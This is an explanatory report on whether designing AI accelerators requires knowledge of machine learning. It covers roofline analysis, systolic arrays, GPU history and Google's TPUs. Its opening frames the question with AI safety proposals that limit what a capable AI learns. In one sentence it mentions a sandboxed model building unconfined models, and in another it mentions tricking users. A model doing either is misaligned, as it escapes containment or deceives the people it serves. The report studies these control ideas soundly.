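# Whether designing AI accelerators requires knowledge of machine learning

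## The question and how AI chips work

An AI accelerator is a computer chip specialised for running or training neural networks, the programs behind language models, image generators and speech recognition. It has tens of thousands of arithmetic units, little of the circuitry that ordinary processors use to handle unpredictable programs, and number formats too coarse for most scientific work. The people who design accelerators usually know a good deal about machine learning, the practice of fitting programs to data, but it is less clear that they need to.

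The question comes from AI safety, where some researchers have suggested limiting what a powerful AI system learns so that people could use it for science and engineering at lower risk. One version would teach the system physics, electronics and computer architecture but not machine learning, so that it could not improve AI systems, including itself. This report calls such a system a restricted designer. If a restricted designer could still produce excellent AI chips, the restriction would fail in an important way, because cheaper computation is one of the main inputs to progress in AI. If it could only make computers better in general, the restriction would work somewhat better, though AI would still benefit.

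### Proposals to limit what an AI knows

*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is an early proposal for limiting what an AI knows. Drexler supposed that AI systems could build better AI systems, that nobody could see what these systems contained, and that commercial pressure ensured their use anyway. Drexler proposed separating the ability to learn from the knowledge learned. Developers would have a capable AI write the smallest program that could still learn well (MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of size). Facts take up room and a good learner can pick them up later, so the small program would start with almost no knowledge. Developers would then teach each copy one specialty from an audited curriculum, a control of inputs that Drexler called "knowledge metering". They could also restart a copy from a saved state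 for every job, so that it kept nothing it had learned on earlier jobs. Drexler's examples of specialists included theorem provers, aircraft designers and computer architects.

Drexler saw that a metered system might work out things nobody had taught it. Reasoning cannot produce some facts, such as Chinese vocabulary, which is an accident of history. But Drexler expected even the smallest learner to retain knowledge of mathematics, statistics and computer science, at least implicitly. Machine learning includes both kinds of knowledge. Much of its theory is statistics and calculus, which an able engineer could redevelop. The facts a chip designer would most want are closer to vocabulary: which networks people run, how large they are, and how much rounding error they tolerate. Drexler also warned that a task can carry information about the world outside it. An order for an AI chip does this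 because it has to state what the chip should compute.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described a simpler scheme called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which inspect a network's inner workings, to check that it was modelling nothing else. Hubinger wanted to keep out knowledge of people, because a system with no model of human behaviour would be much worse at tricking its users. The scheme does not exclude machine learning, which is part of engineering and mathematics, and one of Hubinger's worries was that a model confined to its sandbox might build other models that were not confined. Withholding machine learning is therefore a further restriction with a different purpose, which is to stop the system from speeding up AI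 development.

Hubinger recognized that STEM AI might speed up AI development, because its inventions might make advanced AI much easier to build. Better chips are an obvious candidate. Such a system could not help align other AI systems, though, since that work requires thinking about humans.

### The computation inside a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function such as max(x, 0). For a whole layer, the multiplications and additions amount to multiplying a vector of inputs by a matrix of weights. *Domain-Specific Architectures* (2026), a chapter in the seventh edition of Hennessy and Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture*, gives the example of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 2,048 outputs. It has 8.4 million weights and takes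 16.8 million operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight. When a layer processes several input vectors together, they form a matrix, and the calculation becomes a matrix product. Three whole numbers fix the shape of any matrix product (an m × k matrix times a k × n matrix), so a page of such triples, with a count beside each, describes most of the arithmetic in a network.

Current language models are transformers, a type of network that adds an operation called attention. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens before it and uses the scores to take a weighted average of their values. Attention too is mostly matrix multiplication, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length of the text.

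Running a finished model is called inference. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) explains that inference has two phases, which place nearly opposite demands on the chip. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once in large matrix products. During decode, it produces one token at a time, and for each new token it reads the model's weights again, along with the keys and values of all earlier tokens. It keeps these keys and values in the key-value cache, which grows with the text. For Llama 3 70B, which has 140 gigabytes of weights, Patel and Singh put the cache at 1.3 gigabytes for a text of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for one of 128,000.

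A network must be trained before it can be used for inference. In training, the chip runs the network on examples, measures the error, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight should change, and repeats. It processes many examples together, so the matrix products are large. Training can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips have to exchange results throughout. A single inference often takes less than a tenth of a second, but a popular model performs so many that together they can require more computation than training.

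### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline bound

A chip can run short of arithmetic units, or it can run short of data to feed them. Arithmetic intensity indicates which will happen: it is the number of arithmetic operations a program performs per byte it moves to or from memory. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, tied this quantity to two properties of the hardware, its peak arithmetic rate P and its memory bandwidth B. For a program of intensity I,

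attainable speed = the lesser of P and B × I.

The two limits are equal at an intensity of P/B. Below that intensity, memory limits speed, so adding arithmetic units doesn't improve it. Above it, more bandwidth doesn't help.

For example, NVIDIA gives the peak rate of its Rubin GPU, a current data-centre chip, as 4 petaflops (4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) for 16-bit numbers, and its memory bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes per second. Dividing the peak rate by the bandwidth gives a critical intensity of about 208 operations per byte.

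Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, because each of the n² outputs needs n multiplications and about n additions. The chip has to move at least 3n² numbers, two matrices in and one out, which is 6n² bytes at two bytes each. The intensity is therefore 2n³/6n², or n/3, which exceeds 208 once n is above 625. For n = 4,096 it is about 1,365, so the chip could in principle run at its full 4 petaflops. This assumes that the chip fetches each number from main memory only once and then reuses it. The need for that reuse is a large part of why accelerators have so much on-chip memory. Prefill and training mostly run at intensities above 208.

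Decode for a single user multiplies an n × n matrix by a single vector. This takes only 2n² operations, but the chip still has to fetch all n² weights, or 2n² bytes. The vectors add little to this when n is large, so the intensity is about 1 operation per byte, however large the matrix. The attainable speed is 19.2 teraflops, about half a percent of the peak. For Llama 3 70B, fetching 140 gigabytes of weights takes 7.3 milliseconds per token, while the arithmetic would take 0.035. One user could get at most about 137 tokens per second from the chip, and its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

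The ways to relieve the memory bottleneck call for different kinds of knowledge. Faster memory raises speed in direct proportion, and an engineer who has never heard of neural networks can supply it. Batching also helps. If the chip serves 200 users together, it can use each weight 200 times per fetch, which raises the intensity to nearly 200. Thinking of this requires only noticing that different requests use the same weights. Batching doesn't help with the key-value cache, because each user has a separate one. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the traffic and doubles the speed, but it also changes the network's outputs. Whether the network still works after that change is a fact about neural networks that can't be derived from the roofline bound.

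The bound itself is part of general computer engineering. Williams and colleagues devised it for multicore processors, and a restricted designer would know it as well as any other designer.

### The stages of designing a chip

Designers start by choosing a workload, meaning the programs the chip will run and the sizes and frequencies of their operations. The choice is partly commercial because a custom chip has high fixed costs. The 2026 edition of *Domain-Specific Architectures* treats a run of 10,000 chips as probably too small to justify them. The choice also commits the designer to one part of AI over another. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes how Google split its line of AI chips in two, with TPU 8t intended mainly for training and TPU 8i for serving models to users. The serving chip has three times the on-chip memory of the training chip, about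 30 percent more memory bandwidth, and a fifth less peak arithmetic throughput. By the roofline measure, its critical intensity for 4-bit numbers is about 1,170 operations per byte, compared with 1,930 for the training chip. Google also rewired the connections between serving chips, so that a message crosses a group of 1,024 chips in at most 7 hops, compared with up to 16 in the older layout. It did this because many models now use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token (a design called mixture-of-experts), so any chip may need to send data to any other. Google's engineers worked on both chips with Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory.

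Next, the architects decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how much memory will sit near them, and how everything connects. Energy drives many of these choices. According to Hennessy and Patterson's textbook, a processor made with an older manufacturing process uses about 125 picojoules for one simple instruction, while a 32-bit addition uses 7 and an 8-bit addition less than 1. In an accelerator, each instruction therefore triggers hundreds of operations. If the designer knows the order in which data will arrive, the accelerator can also do without caches, which hold data a program is likely to need next.

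The number format determines the range and precision of every stored value, and the right format depends on the use. Scientific computing normally uses 64-bit numbers. NVIDIA lists the Rubin GPU at 33 teraflops at 64 bits, 4,000 at 16 bits, and 35,000 at 4 bits for training. A designer who thought the same matrix products were for physics would have divided the chip's area very differently.

Engineers then write the design as register-transfer-level code, or RTL, which specifies what the circuit computes and stores on each clock cycle. To verify the RTL, they compare its outputs with those of an executable reference, a program that gives the exact output the hardware must produce for any input. During layout, engineers use software to place the circuits and route the wires within limits on timing, heat and area. A factory then makes the chip. An engineer can do all of this design work without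 knowing what the numbers represent, because whether a multiplier is correct doesn't depend on what its products are used for.

So if knowledge of AI matters, it matters early, when designers choose the workload, architecture and number format. Those choices are also the hardest to change later. *Enabling Cross-Domain Communication* (Klaiber, Acosta et al., 2021), a position paper from the engineering company Bosch, notes that hardware teams have few chances to make wide-reaching changes once they have frozen an architecture.

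### Four amounts of information

A designer who knows nothing about AI can still make general-purpose improvements, such as a better manufacturing process, that help most programs. The designer might also build a good matrix multiplier, since scientific computing uses matrix multiplication heavily and engineers had worked out efficient grids of multipliers for it, called systolic arrays, by about 1980. But the designer would have no reason to prefer the sizes, the balance of memory to arithmetic, or the number formats that suit neural networks.

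A designer can learn a lot from a workload description, a list or recording of the operations a program performs, even with no account of what they are for. *A Survey on Domain-Specific Memory Architectures* (Soldavini and Pilato, 2021) gives the example of a filter that slides an n × n window across an image. When the window moves by one pixel, all but n of its n² values are the same as before, so a small buffer can hold the old values and the chip need fetch only the n new ones. A designer could discover this from a record of memory addresses without learning that the values were pixels. The workload description is also enough to compute arithmetic intensity and size memories to match. But the designer has to treat the description as fixed, because it doesn't show which results must be exact and which could be rough.

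The description may also reveal more than intended. A recording of decode would show enormous tables of constants, read repeatedly in the same order, with sums passing through max(x, 0) between reads. A strong engineer who knows statistics might well guess that the constants came from fitting a function to data. This is an example of Drexler's problem of inferred knowledge.

An executable reference is even more helpful when it comes with an accuracy test, which scores how well a neural network works after someone has changed its arithmetic. The designer can try 8-bit numbers, then 4-bit ones, and keep whatever passes. Trial and error replaces understanding, at least for the networks in the test, but it is less certain how well the result carries over to other networks. Patel and Singh report that in language models above roughly 6.7 billion weights, certain internal values are about a hundred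 times larger than the rest, and a naive conversion to 8-bit integers then seriously harms accuracy. A designer who tested only smaller models could have approved that conversion and built a chip around it. This example doesn't clearly show that theory beats testing, because people who understood neural networks also had to discover the problem by measurement, although they did know to keep measuring as the models grew.

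A designer at the far end understands why the computation has its form and what in it could be different. Attention runs in several parallel copies called heads, and in older models each head had its own keys and values. According to Patel and Singh, a text of 128,000 tokens would need a key-value cache of 68.7 gigabytes in Llama 2 7B but only 17.2 gigabytes in Llama 3 8B, even though Llama 3 8B is slightly larger. The newer model needs less because groups of heads share keys and values, with little loss of quality. A designer working from a description of Llama 2 would have planned a memory system to hold the full 68.7 gigabytes, while one who understood attention could have asked whether the heads needed separate keys and values. Choosing the hardware, the software and sometimes the network together is called co-design.

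### Three views of what a designer needs

Hennessy and Patterson hold that chip designers have to learn the application. In the sixth-edition version of their chapter, *Domain-Specific Architectures* (2019), they write that architects must now "shed their blinders and learn application domains and algorithms", and the 2026 edition keeps the sentence. For decades, architects could speed up programs without knowing what they were for, because each new generation of chips provided more transistors without using more power. Once power became the limit, small changes to general processors could yield improvements of perhaps 10 percent, and larger gains required giving up generality. To decide which general features to remove, an architect must know which ones the application doesn't need. Designers of a specialised chip can also change the program, and to do that safely they must know what it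 is meant to achieve.

The pace of change in AI strengthens the case. By the 2026 edition's figures, transformers made up none of Google's production inference on its first TPU in July 2016 and 57 percent of the work on its TPU v4 training chip in October 2022. A recording made in 2016 would not have included them. Still, Hennessy and Patterson draw their advice from practice, and they do not report anyone trying to do without the knowledge and failing. A workload description also contains some of what they ask architects to learn, such as the order of memory accesses or the kind of parallelism available.

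People who think a formal description is enough start from that last point. Two programs that perform identical operations on identical data will run identically on any given chip, whatever their purposes, so a complete enough record of an application's operations captures everything that affects its speed. Practice gives this some support. Klaiber and colleagues write that building special instructions or dedicated accelerators requires "a detailed and formalized description of the workload", and they also base decisions about memory size and bandwidth on it. The 2026 edition lists only a few matrix operations and a handful of simple functions that a neural network chip must do well. Drexler sketched an engineering system in which one component would talk with the users and turn their wishes into a formal, essentially physical description, and specialists would design from that description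 alone.

A description covers the computation as it stands, but much of the gain comes from changing the computation. Klaiber and colleagues acknowledge that setting the constraints for a whole system takes deep knowledge of the application as well as the hardware, and that a change in the workload can make earlier decisions obsolete. A defender of the restriction can answer that the humans who place the order might supply the missing knowledge. They could state which results may be approximate, provide an accuracy test, and say which networks they expect to run in three years. That seems right, but the restriction would then limit what the AI could do for AI hardware by itself much more than what AI companies could do with its help.

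A more dismissive view is that the distinction hardly matters, because general improvements benefit AI anyway. The roofline bound strongly supports this view. In decode for a single user, speed is proportional to memory bandwidth, so a memory engineer who doubled Rubin's 19.2 terabytes per second would halve the 7.3 milliseconds per token without needing to know any machine learning. The 2026 edition describes high-bandwidth memory as a standard product that many accelerators use, and reports that data-centre investment has shifted from ordinary servers to AI chips. A gain in memory or manufacturing would therefore reach AI quickly, perhaps before it reached other uses. Hubinger's warning about STEM AI also did not depend on the system knowing any machine learning.

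How much this matters depends on the size of the gains. The 2026 edition contrasts the improvements of 10 percent or less that researchers claim for general-purpose processors with the gains of 3 to 10 times or more that companies report for specialised hardware. The comparison is rough, because it sets academic simulations beside companies' accounts of their own products, and it covers only architecture. Manufacturing and memory can improve by much more than 10 percent over a few years. For those, the dismissive position looks correct, and AI would still benefit from the improvements if knowledge of machine learning were withheld. For architecture, the gap is wide enough that it matters a good deal whether a restricted designer could achieve the specialised gains or only the general ones.

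## Graphics chips and systolic arrays built before deep learning

Two designs that AI now relies on, the systolic array and the graphics chip, came from engineers who were working on other problems. These designs are about the closest historical examples of a restricted designer's work. Nobody kept the engineers from reading about neural networks, but the reasons they published for their designs come from graphics, signal processing and scientific computing.

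### How a systolic array multiplies matrices

By the late 1970s a single chip had room for a multiplier, and engineers could expect chips to hold many more soon. In *Systolic Arrays for (VLSI)*, Kung and Leiserson (1979) proposed a cheap way to arrange them in a grid of identical cells, each wired only to its neighbours. (VLSI, or very-large-scale integration, means putting very many circuits on one chip.) Each cell multiplies two incoming numbers, adds the product to a running total, and passes numbers on. The arrays are called systolic because data moves through them in regular pulses, like blood pumped by a heart.

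In Kung and Leiserson's matrix multiplier, the cells form a hexagonal pattern and the running totals move between cells along with the matrix entries. A square version, which appears in lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College, is easier to follow because each cell keeps one entry of the answer. Multiplying a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) takes a grid of four cells. Rows of the first matrix enter from the left and columns of the second from the top, with the second row and the second column starting one step later. At each step, a cell multiplies the two numbers that have just arrived and adds the product to its total. It then passes the number from the left on to the right, and the number from above on down.

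| Step | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 5 + 2×7 = 19 | 1×6 = 6 | 3×5 = 15 | |
| 3 | | 6 + 2×8 = 22 | 15 + 4×7 = 43 | 3×6 = 18 |
| 4 | | | | 18 + 4×8 = 50 |

The final totals, 19, 22, 43 and 50, are the entries of the product. The late start makes the right numbers meet. For example, the 3 and the 6 both reach the bottom right cell at step 3.

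In this example, memory supplied eight numbers and the grid used each one twice. Multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices on a 100 × 100 grid would take 20,000 fetches, with each number used 100 times. A single multiplier that fetched both inputs for every multiplication would need 2 million. Kung (1982) argued for this reuse in *Why Systolic Architectures?*, reasoning that memory bandwidth limits computations more often than arithmetic does. Williams and colleagues described the same memory limit in their roofline bound 27 years later.

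Kung and Leiserson imagined their arrays as inexpensive attachments to an ordinary computer, used for solving systems of linear equations, filtering signals and computing Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its frequencies. Kung's longer list of uses in 1982 included image processing, sorting, text matching and database operations, but not neural networks. He thought the method would suit almost any regular problem with more operations than inputs and outputs. He also called the choice of which task deserves a special chip "most fundamental", but set it aside because it depends on the application. An engineer could therefore learn from the theory how to build a matrix multiplier, but not whether anyone would want an enormous one. Deep learning later brought the design back to prominence, as IEEE's *Systolic arrays* recounts, and Google built its TPUs around it.

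### From games to scientific computing

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, draws three-dimensional scenes by repeating simple arithmetic over many points. It multiplies a 4 × 4 matrix by a vector to place each triangle corner on the screen, then computes a colour for each pixel. The points are mostly independent, so the chip can work on many at once. *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)* (Dally, Keckler and Kirk, 2021) traces how this hardware spread to other uses. Game developers wanted to create their own visual effects, so in 2001 and 2002 NVIDIA made the calculations for corners and pixels programmable.

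Scientists then noticed how much arithmetic these chips could do. NVIDIA's GeForce 6 could do up to 108 billion operations per second, compared with about 8 billion for an ordinary processor (a CPU) of the time. The chips were awkward to use because a scientist had to express a calculation as drawing triangles and read the answer from the finished image. Researchers at Stanford had developed a language called Brook for a different kind of parallel processor, and they adapted it to GPUs. Brook's main developer, Ian Buck, joined NVIDIA in 2004 and with others created CUDA, which the company released in 2007.

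With CUDA, a programmer writes a short function for one item of data, and the GPU runs thousands of copies of it. Copies in the same group share a small memory on the chip, so they can fetch common data once and reuse it, much as the cells of a systolic array do. Nickolls, Buck and colleagues wrote in *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* (2008) that the design was motivated by researchers who wanted to use GPUs for general calculation. The early applications they described reconstructed MRI scans, simulated molecules and tracked bodies in space under gravity, and ran 10 to 263 times faster than programs on serial CPUs. Their closest example to machine learning was a student exercise in k-means clustering, which sorts data into groups.

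### Neural networks on graphics chips

Some researchers tried neural networks on GPUs before CUDA. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, later trained the layers of deep belief networks, an early type of many-layered network, on a GeForce GTX 280 gaming card with 240 cores. They compared it with a dual-core CPU running a highly optimised matrix library, a tougher test than a serial program. The GPU was 12.9 times faster on the smallest network, which had about 590,000 weights, and 72.6 times faster on the largest, which had 45 million. On the largest network, a pass through a million examples took 29 minutes on the GPU and almost 35 hours on the CPU.

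Raina and colleagues attributed the larger speedups on bigger networks to the GPU's better use of big matrices, but most of the increase came from the CPU taking longer per weight. Between their second and third networks, the number of weights grew about ninefold, while the GPU's time grew 7.5-fold and the CPU's 31-fold. Most deep belief networks of the time had only a few million weights, and at that size the GPU, a chip made for games, was still about 16 times faster than the CPU.

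The gain required some machine learning work. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, but only 0.5 percent of that time went to arithmetic. The computer spent the rest moving data to and from the graphics card, so Raina and colleagues kept all the weights on the card throughout training. They also devised a more parallel algorithm for sparse coding, a learning method that describes each input as a mixture of a few building blocks, and achieved a 5- to 15-fold speedup. Someone who knew only the chip could have suggested keeping data on the card, but redesigning the sparse coding algorithm required understanding the method.

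In 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* presented the result that persuaded most of the field. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network, now known as AlexNet, to identify the objects in photographs. It had 60 million weights, and training it on 1.2 million images took five to six days on two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards. A variant won that year's ImageNet competition. Its five best guesses omitted the correct label for 15.3 percent of the images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

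The hardware shaped AlexNet's design. Each graphics card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split the network evenly between two cards. The cards exchanged data only at certain layers, partly to keep communication to an acceptable share of the computation. The researchers also had to write their own fast GPU code for convolution, the operation that slides small filters across an image. They expected to do better simply by waiting for faster GPUs and larger datasets.

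### Why the hardware transferred

Graphics, physical simulation and neural networks all apply the same arithmetic to large, regular collections of numbers, but the matrices in graphics are tiny. Games contributed parallel arithmetic and the bandwidth to supply it with data. Large matrix products were already common in scientific computing, and Raina and colleagues could compute theirs with an existing GPU library for linear algebra. An engineer who had studied only weather models and molecular simulations would have had good reasons to build both the chip and the library.

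High-bandwidth memory, which accelerators now use to hold a network's weights, also came to AI from graphics. It consists of stacked memory chips mounted right beside the processor, which allows far more wires between the two than an ordinary circuit board does. AMD developed it with the memory maker SK Hynix and first sold it in 2015, on graphics cards for games. ACM SIGGRAPH's *What Started as a Pixel Pusher Became the Heart of AI* (2025) includes it among the features that vendors added to GPUs after AlexNet. The date is right, but engineers already had enough reason to want it for games. It began as a general-purpose improvement, and a designer with no knowledge of machine learning could have invented it.

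### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, gives a reason to doubt that chip designers can ignore AI and still serve it well. Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. By 1989 researchers were training convolutional networks with backpropagation, the method still in use. But by Hooker's account, deep networks gained wide acceptance only about three decades after these methods were invented, largely because CPUs were bad at matrix multiplication. GPUs changed that through what Hooker calls a fluke.

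Hooker's history also includes chips designed for neural networks, such as an analog chip in 1991 and the HipNet-1 in 1998. Hooker considers them promising but short-lived, because custom silicon was expensive to revise and there was no consumer market to pay for it. Gamers provided that market for GPUs. A large market therefore did more for AI hardware at the time than knowledge of neural networks did, which gives some support to the view that chip designers don't need that knowledge.

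But if researchers favour whatever runs well on existing chips, GPUs fit neural networks well partly because researchers mostly neglected ideas that ran badly on them. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an attempt to fix image networks' difficulty with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. Perhaps a designer who knew more about AI would have built a chip that ran capsule networks well, or some better idea that nobody pursued. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a losing idea would have succeeded on other hardware, so we can't tell how much was lost.

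Selection of methods that suited the hardware can explain only part of the fit between GPUs and neural networks. Convolutional networks came more than a decade before programmable GPUs, so nobody invented them to suit the chips. Researchers did adapt to the hardware later, but the adaptations that Raina, Krizhevsky and their colleagues describe were modest compared with the existing method, which was already built on multiplying matrices. Chip designers seem to have needed little knowledge of AI to get from a CPU to a chip that was 10 or 20 times faster at neural networks. Beyond that, AI researchers settled for the hardware that existed, and the lottery argument explains why this compromise is hard to see in hindsight.

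*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) says the hardware lottery sped up deep learning by concentrating effort on what GPUs could run, but may now be holding back alternatives to transformers. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware, by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available and so creating a market for them. In both cases, people who understand machine learning do much of the work of matching software to chips. A restricted designer would benefit from that work without doing any of it, because AI researchers would have a strong incentive to adapt their networks to a fast new chip, as they did with GPUs.

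### What the chips lacked

The GPUs of 2012 were still far from being accelerators. Dally and colleagues describe what Kepler, the generation NVIDIA introduced that year, lacked. Its fast arithmetic used 32-bit numbers, which are more precise than most neural networks need. Its most complex arithmetic instruction performed one multiplication and one addition per item of data. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) estimates that, on an older manufacturing process, fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its inputs takes about 30 picojoules, while a 32-bit multiplication and addition together take about 4.6. By those figures, about 87 percent of the energy was overhead. NVIDIA later gained a great deal from shorter number formats and from instructions that multiply small matrices, which spread this overhead over many operations. Kepler also lacked the fast direct links between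 GPUs that NVIDIA added a few years later, when networks had become too large for a single chip.

A designer could have found reasons for some of these features without knowing about AI. Kung and Leiserson had shown how to build a matrix multiplier more than 30 years earlier, and simulations multiply matrices too. Large simulations also run on many GPUs at once. The Titan supercomputer, the world's fastest in November 2012, had 18,688 of them. But without knowing about AI, the designer would have had no reason to give matrix multiplication so much of the chip.

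Number formats are a harder case, because scientific users wanted more precision, while neural networks needed shorter numbers. Rounding errors can build up over a long simulation, so NVIDIA added 64-bit arithmetic for its scientific users. Its first CUDA chip, in 2006, had none, but by 2010 its Fermi generation could perform 750 billion 64-bit operations per second.

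## Google's TPUs and the models they were designed for

Google began designing its first accelerator in 2013 in response to a forecast of its demand for neural network computation. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a projection that Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day and neural networks recognised the speech. The company had discussed special hardware since 2006, but the few programs that could use it ran on spare machines at almost no extra cost. The projected demand made special hardware worth paying for, so Google bought GPUs for training and built its own chip for inference, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which the team designed, verified, built and deployed in 15 months.

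### What the first designers knew

In July 2016, Google's engineers counted which kinds of neural networks the company's deployed TPUs were running. Multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the previous layer, used 61 percent of the TPUs. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, used 29 percent, and convolutional networks used only 5 percent.

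This count came too late to guide the design, but it suggests that someone can know about machine learning without knowing the workload. All nine papers on neural network accelerators at a leading computer architecture conference that year looked at convolutional networks. Jouppi and colleagues suspect that these networks attracted researchers because they were prominent in competitions. A restricted designer with a description of the workload on Google's servers would have known better which networks to design for.

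The core of the TPU is a systolic array of 256 × 256 multipliers for 8-bit integers, which can perform 92 trillion operations per second. An 8-bit multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one, which helped the engineers fit 25 times as many multipliers as a contemporary GPU. They added 28 megabytes of on-chip memory that software manages directly, and left out caches, speculation and other features that ordinary processors use to guess what a program will do next. Control logic takes up 2 percent of the chip.

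Most of these choices require a description of the workload and a good knowledge of hardware. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) uses figures that the engineer Mark Horowitz presented in 2014 to illustrate the main insight, that a large systolic array avoids using most of the energy a CPU spends on control and memory access. The team also used the roofline bound to size the memory for running totals. The chip needs about 1,350 multiply-adds per byte of weights to reach its peak rate. The engineers rounded this up to 2,048 sets of totals, then doubled it so that the chip could work on one half while software handled the other.

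The 8-bit integers are different. Developers had trained the networks in floating point, so somebody had to test whether they would survive the conversion.

### How much of the gain came from knowing the workload

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with a CPU and a GPU that Google was using at the same time.

| | Intel Haswell CPU | NVIDIA K80 GPU (one die) | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 22 nm | 28 nm | 28 nm |
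| Peak rate (trillion operations per second) | 1.3, floating point | 2.8, floating point | 92, 8-bit |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 51 | 160 | 34 |
| Power when busy (watts) | 145 | 98 | 40 |
| Average speed, weighted by use | 1 | 1.9 | 29.2 |

Excluding the host server's power, the TPU did 41 to 83 times as much work per watt as the CPU and 25 to 29 times as much as the GPU, depending on how one averages the results from the six test networks. Its speed advantage varied widely between networks. The TPU ran one convolutional network 71 times as fast as the CPU, but it ran one recurrent network only 1.2 times as fast, which was the same speed as the GPU.

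Numerical precision explains a good part of the gap. The CPU ran the networks in floating point, and when the team converted one network to 8-bit integers, it ran about 3.5 times faster on the CPU. If all six networks had gained as much, the TPU's advantage per watt over the CPU would have been 12 to 24 times. The manufacturing process can't explain the gap, because the TPU's was no newer than the GPU's and older than the CPU's.

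The GPU's age also affects the comparison. The K80 belonged to the Kepler generation of 2012. NVIDIA's P40, which came out too late to be included, could perform 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the TPU's peak, but it needed 250 watts and a newer manufacturing process.

Another part of the gap came from the response-time limits of Google's services. For one perceptron, developers required the chip to answer 99 percent of requests within about 7 milliseconds. Under that limit, the GPU could process only 16 inputs at a time and produce 13,461 results per second, while the TPU could process 200 at a time and produce 225,000, or 16.7 times as many. With a limit of 10 milliseconds, the GPU could have processed 64 inputs at a time, and the ratio would have fallen to 7.7. The limit depends on how long users are willing to wait, and a customer could have specified it when ordering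 the chip.

The TPU could also have been much better without any more knowledge of machine learning. Four of the six networks were limited by memory bandwidth. The team modelled a version with the GPU's type of memory, which they thought they could have built with more time, and found that it would have run the workload about 3.2 times as fast. They also modelled a larger array of 512 × 512 multipliers and found that it would have been slightly slower. For example, one recurrent network used 600 × 600 matrices. The TPU's 256-wide array covers such a matrix in nine steps of 2 microseconds each, or 18 microseconds in total. A 512-wide array needs only four steps, but each takes 8 microseconds, for a total of 32, and much of the array does no useful work. A restricted designer could have done both calculations from a list of matrix sizes.

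Machine learning's clearest contribution to the design was low-precision arithmetic, which designers could have justified with an accuracy test. Much of the remaining advantage came from filling the chip with multipliers and leaving out almost everything else. To risk leaving out that much, a designer has to know which computations the chip will run, but probably doesn't have to know what they are for.

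### What the designers did not foresee

The strict time limits surprised the TPU team. In 2014 some people had told them that services would collect large batches of inputs, enough for the chip to reach its peak rate. The developers of one recurrent network said that they could wait 10 milliseconds, but cut this to 7 when they moved to the TPU. The chip met the limits because it has no caches or speculation, so the time it takes to do its work is predictable. This was partly luck, since the engineers had omitted those features mainly to save space and energy.

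Google's first TPU could not train networks. Jouppi recalls that in late 2014, while a factory was making the chip, the team realised that training was holding back new models, so they began work on a training chip, TPU v2. In early 2015, during its design, researchers introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network and can make training up to 14 times faster. It needs many simple vector operations, so the engineers gave the vector unit a second dimension, eight values deep, and added an inverse square root operation. A workload description from 2014 would not have included batch normalisation, but a colleague who followed the research could have sent the designers an updated one.

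The networks continued to change. The 2026 figures below come from *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), and the rest come from *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023). Google first published the February 2020 figures in its 2021 paper on the lessons of three TPU generations.

| Date | Work counted | Perceptrons and recommendation models | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformers |
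|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Inference | 61% | 29% | 5% | |
| April 2019 | Both | 27% | 21% | 24% | 21% |
| February 2020 | Inference | 25% | 29% | 18% | 28% |
| October 2022 | Training | 24% | 2% | 12% | 57% |
| 2026 | Training | | under 0.5% | | 74% |

Some rows count inference and others training, so they are not strictly comparable, but the trend is clear. All the transformer work in February 2020 was on BERT, a language model Google researchers published in October 2018. A new TPU system takes two years or more to design, build and deploy, so anyone designing a chip for early 2020 had to start before BERT existed.

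Designers also risk specialising a chip for models that later fall out of use. Recurrent networks made up 29 percent of inference on Google's TPUs in early 2020, and a designer working from a recording of that workload could reasonably have given them special circuits. According to the 2023 paper by Jouppi and colleagues, those circuits would have been of little use once recurrent networks fell out of favour. Google chose a more general design for TPU v4. The team began work on it two years before the paper on GPT-3, the model that drew wide interest to large language models. Google later used TPU v4 to train PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, at 57.8 percent of peak speed for 50 days.

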